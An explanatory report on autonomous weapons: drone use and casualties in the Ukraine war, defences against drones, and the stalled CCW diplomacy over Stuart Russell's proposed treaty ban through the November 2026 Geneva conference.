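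Bombs were also used in one of the deadliest attacks on civilians of the war. On 2 November several hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to collect humanitarian aid. Ukrainian authorities counted 72 dead, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), and the UN has so far confirmed that dozens of them were civilians. The death toll was higher than the number of civilians killed by short-range drones in all of October.

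The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people, and nobody has published a death toll for the ten drones near Bakhmut. Neither attack comes near mass killing. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) cites UN figures showing that weapons of every kind have killed almost 18,000 civilians in Ukraine since February 2022, less than half of even the lower estimate of 40,000 deaths from a million autonomous drones. Ukraine builds ten million drones a year, so the number of drones alone does not produce deaths on that scale. Most of them need a pilot, and armies use them one at a time against enemy forces.

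### Defences

Jamming has shaped the drones more than any other defence, because it gave both armies a reason to move decisions from the pilot to the software. Decoys may still fool the software, and LB.ua discusses using dummy targets against AI guidance. Russell told the House of Lords committee that a copy of a weapon's recognition code would be extremely valuable for making decoys and protecting real targets. Ukraine now has some of Russia's recognition code, because Russia left it unencrypted.

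Simple barriers can also stop drones. A photograph published by Tu.no shows a piloted Russian drone caught in a safety net over a road in the eastern town of Druzhkivka. This gives some support to Scharre's 2017 remark about chicken wire, though he was talking about much smaller drones, and a net over a road protects only the people who use that road.

Defenders also use drones to intercept attacking drones. Powers cites a Ukrainian charity that reports interceptors can bring down Russia's long-range Geran drones for less than $2,000 each, though the charity funds these interceptors and so has an interest in promoting them. At that price, an interceptor still costs up to five times as much as a $400 FPV drone, so interceptors make more sense against large, expensive drones than against a mass of small ones.

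Attackers have responded with more drones. In August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to raise this to 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Even 1,000 a day is far below the tens of thousands at once that Russell has in mind. But the October casualties from long-range weapons show that defences have not made cities safe from much smaller attacks.

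### Other users and other wars

Armed groups were using drones before 2021. Russell told the House of Lords committee that Islamic State had bought civilian drones and converted them to carry weapons, but human pilots flew them. The two experiments in Ukraine are far from the mass production that Russell thinks would let such groups obtain autonomous weapons.

In Gaza, the main controversy over AI has been about how targets are chosen before an attack. *Scientific American* mentions media reports that Israel used AI to compile a database of tens of thousands of suspected militants. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives". Such a database could lead to a great many deaths, but it is not an autonomous weapon if people decide whether to attack those listed in it.

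Components are already spreading more easily than finished weapons. Nvidia does not sell the Molniya's computer in Russia, but Ruberry reports that it is available through resale markets. A group could buy the same computer that way, but it would still need the drones and the software.

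## What became of the treaty ban Russell called for?

States have neither banned autonomous weapons nor agreed to negotiate a ban. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW gave their experts two more years to draft rules for these weapons and left open whether the rules will be binding.

### What Russell wanted to ban

Russell would prefer a treaty against every weapon that selects human targets on its own. He doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrust one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest, as he had in Geneva in 2015. His model was Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls that the United States renounced them unilaterally in 1969 and that Britain then helped start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention.

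He told the House of Lords committee that much of the debate rests on a "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own forces and allies will have autonomous weapons. The weapons keep soldiers safe only while the enemy has none. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) raised a similar concern in an August 2026 working paper, warning that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons aimed at people.

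Russell has also considered a narrower treaty. In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, where they discussed prohibiting only weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ordnance below 400 grams. Russian diplomats had called an international meeting because they feared an arms race after an engineer in Russia designed musket balls that exploded inside their victims. Russell says the ban still holds, at least approximately. A similar limit on autonomous weapons could prevent mass attacks by tiny drones while letting the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

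Russell thought this would be better than nothing but far from ideal. States would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, manufacturers would keep pressing against the size limit, and a black market would probably emerge. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had succeeded partly because they were morally simple. The chemical weapons ban forbids armies to use even the irritant gases that many police forces use at home.

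The effect of the compromise would also depend on the limit chosen. A minimum of 400 grams of explosive would ban, and might therefore prevent, the three-gram drone in Russell's scenario, but it would permit weapons that companies already advertise, such as the Kargu, which carries at least a kilogram.

### How inspectors would enforce it

A committee member asked Russell how inspectors could detect autonomy when it may consist only of lines of code. He agreed that they could not detect it by reading software, because the owner could reprogram every weapon after the inspectors left. He proposed controlling the physical weapons and their mass production instead, with rules like those that stop companies from diverting civilian chemicals into chemical weapons.

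Inspectors would still have to distinguish autonomous weapons from piloted ones, and Russell suggested two rules for that. Piloted weapons would need an "air gap", a physical separation between the onboard computer and the circuits that fire the weapon, so that new software alone could not make them autonomous. A country would also need a suitable number of piloting stations for its piloted weapons.

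The war in Ukraine has exposed weaknesses in both rules. An air gap makes sense for a drone that drops grenades or launches missiles, but software can steer a drone that explodes on impact into a person without access to a firing circuit. Counting piloting stations is a problem because one pilot can use up hundreds of expendable drones. An army with millions of drones in storage may therefore have far fewer stations than drones even if a human flies every one. Inspectors would have to know how quickly the army uses up its drones.

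### The case against a ban

American and British diplomats have long argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by identifying targets more accurately than people do. Russell calls this perhaps the most serious argument in the weapons' favour. It requires software that recognises legitimate targets better than humans, which he thought was probably impossible in 2015 but less remote by 2022. He objects that the argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they have used remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate.

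The United States restated its case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*. The US argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that states could adopt a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. Russell had mocked an earlier non-binding American text, a political declaration of February 2023. He told the Lords that almost all of its requirements, apart from the one on nuclear weapons, "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches".

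The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing humanitarian law is sufficient (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, Reuters). That law already prohibits the massacres Russell fears, but it doesn't limit how many autonomous weapons a state may build, and he worries that people who ignore the law will get hold of these weapons.

Britain's position puzzled him more. The government said in 2013 that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human intervention, yet it opposed a treaty against them. Russell told the committee that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, this was "military suicide", because Britain would renounce them while insisting that its enemies be free to use them. He could explain it only by Britain's narrow definition of "autonomous", which he thought covered weapons that may never exist. In 2016 the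 defence secretary, Michael Fallon, had replied to AI researchers, "It is too soon to ban something we simply cannot define".

In Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Trager replied to Russell's article and challenged the precedent Russell relies on, the ban on biological weapons. Trager argued that major powers generally do not give up important military technologies for which they have no substitute. They accepted the ban because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. When the Soviet Union broke the treaty with a large weapons programme, the other members' security did not suffer much. Trager expects major powers to keep autonomous weapons because these will probably do things that no other weapon can, and he expects smaller states to do the same if they fear their rivals will.

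He therefore wants to stop the most advanced versions from spreading and to build norms about their use afterwards, as governments did with nuclear weapons. He admits this might fail, and that the major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that went without them.

Jamming in Ukraine supports Trager's point about substitutes, since an autonomous drone can finish an attack when a piloted one would lose its signal. His argument is weaker against a ban on small anti-personnel drones, because armies have many other ways to kill soldiers. His alternative also depends on keeping the weapons inside the countries that make them. Russell expects terrorists to get them from those countries through the arms trade, so he wants to stop the major powers' production too.

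### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it restricts. A protocol binds only the states that join it. But the parties adopt decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol even though it would never have to join it.

The treaty worked in 1995, when its parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people before such weapons came into widespread use. The ICRC (2026) cites that protocol in an advocacy paper as proof that preventive bans can succeed. But blinding lasers fit Trager's rule, because soldiers already had other ways to disable an enemy.

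Discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2014 with open meetings, where Russell was one of the technical experts. Another expert, from the AI company DeepMind, lost interest after organisers offered only a 30-minute slot. A former UN disarmament chief recalls in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that few of the diplomats knew the subject. In 2016 the talks moved to a Group of Governmental Experts, which could adopt reports only by consensus.

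The CCW's Sixth Review Conference opened five days after the BBC broadcast Russell's lecture. The parties hold these conferences about every five years, and the United Nations' *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022) dates this one to 13–17 December 2021. The parties did not agree on a way forward. A group of 23 states warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if its results matched the urgency of the problem.

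Russell concluded in 2022 that the diplomacy would "inevitably" move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity. He was partly right. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, Resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for Resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee approved another draft by 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions, 日本時事新聞 reports. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against the draft, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

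However, in the October draft the Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to begin the negotiations rather than taking them over itself. This returned the matter to a body where one state can stop it.

Meanwhile, in 2023, the parties in Geneva asked the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), but not to draft the instrument itself. Most supporters of a treaty were no longer asking for the total ban that Russell preferred. The proposal under discussion was to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

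Support for negotiations grew over the following two years. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate. The parties' annual meeting that month lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, delegates skipped the general debate and adopted the final report.

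### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts worked from a draft that their chair revised after each session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen any paragraph until the last day. Before the final session, Belgium warned delegates against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

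The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The complaint appears in the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Switzerland and Panama also regretted the omissions.

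The group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons, close to Russell's definition. The description excluded cases where the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. In the transcript, Britain, whose definition Russell had found obstructive, "warmly welcomes" the report. The states also accepted that commanders should limit the kinds of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

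The ICRC, however, objected that the group had largely restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people. The second ban would have covered the weapons in Russell's forecast.

On 22 October, fifty states called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russell had told the Lords three years earlier that Russia was refusing to let civil society groups speak. By the middle of the week, campaigners had counted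 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The competing plans differed over both the legal status of the rules and the time allowed to write them:

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
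| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal at the conference | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the closed meetings in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes that a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, states had put all the plan's operative parts in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. During Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

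The UN treaty talks ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). At about two, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

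The adopted final document, as reported by 日本時事新聞, confirms the result. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts are to draft an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be, and to recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will also consider whether humanitarian law needs any development at all. Their first session opens on 1 March 2027.

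This still goes further than the 2023 task, since the experts must now write the instrument, not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

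Campaigners blame Russia and the United States, but the evidence about each country's conduct differs. The final document doesn't name any state that objected. Løvold's account of the last night and the *Guardian* both attribute the decisive objections to Russia. Russia's public statements are consistent with this. In September, its delegate said that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions".

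In September the American delegate praised the experts' report and asked for more time and technical work, without ruling out an instrument. The November working paper showed that the United States wanted a non-binding one. The United States thus openly opposed the majority's aim, though Russia did more to change the final wording. Other governments also preferred to go slowly. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology.

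### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. One option is a majority vote in the General Assembly. Russell's example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose verification he worked on for more than a decade. The Assembly adopted it in 1996 after another consensus body in Geneva had failed to agree. The example is discouraging because the treaty has still not entered into force. It cannot do so until every state on a specified list ratifies it, and several, including the United States, have not.

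Willing governments could also negotiate outside the United Nations. The ban on anti-personnel landmines came about this way, after six non-governmental organisations began a campaign against them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ban.

Some governments that want negotiations oppose moving them to a separate process. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned that separate processes would deepen the divisions between states. South Korea wanted all the major states involved. Their concern is particularly relevant to Russell's proposal because it depends on stopping mass production. A treaty without the main drone-producing countries would not stop their production, though it could still commit its members not to build or buy the weapons.

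Russell has also looked for support outside governments. In 2022 he was trying to persuade the professional societies of engineers and computer scientists to take a position against autonomous weapons, as physicists had against nuclear weapons and biologists against biological ones. A professional boycott would not need any government's consent, but the developers running the experiments in Ukraine have already found engineers willing to do the work.
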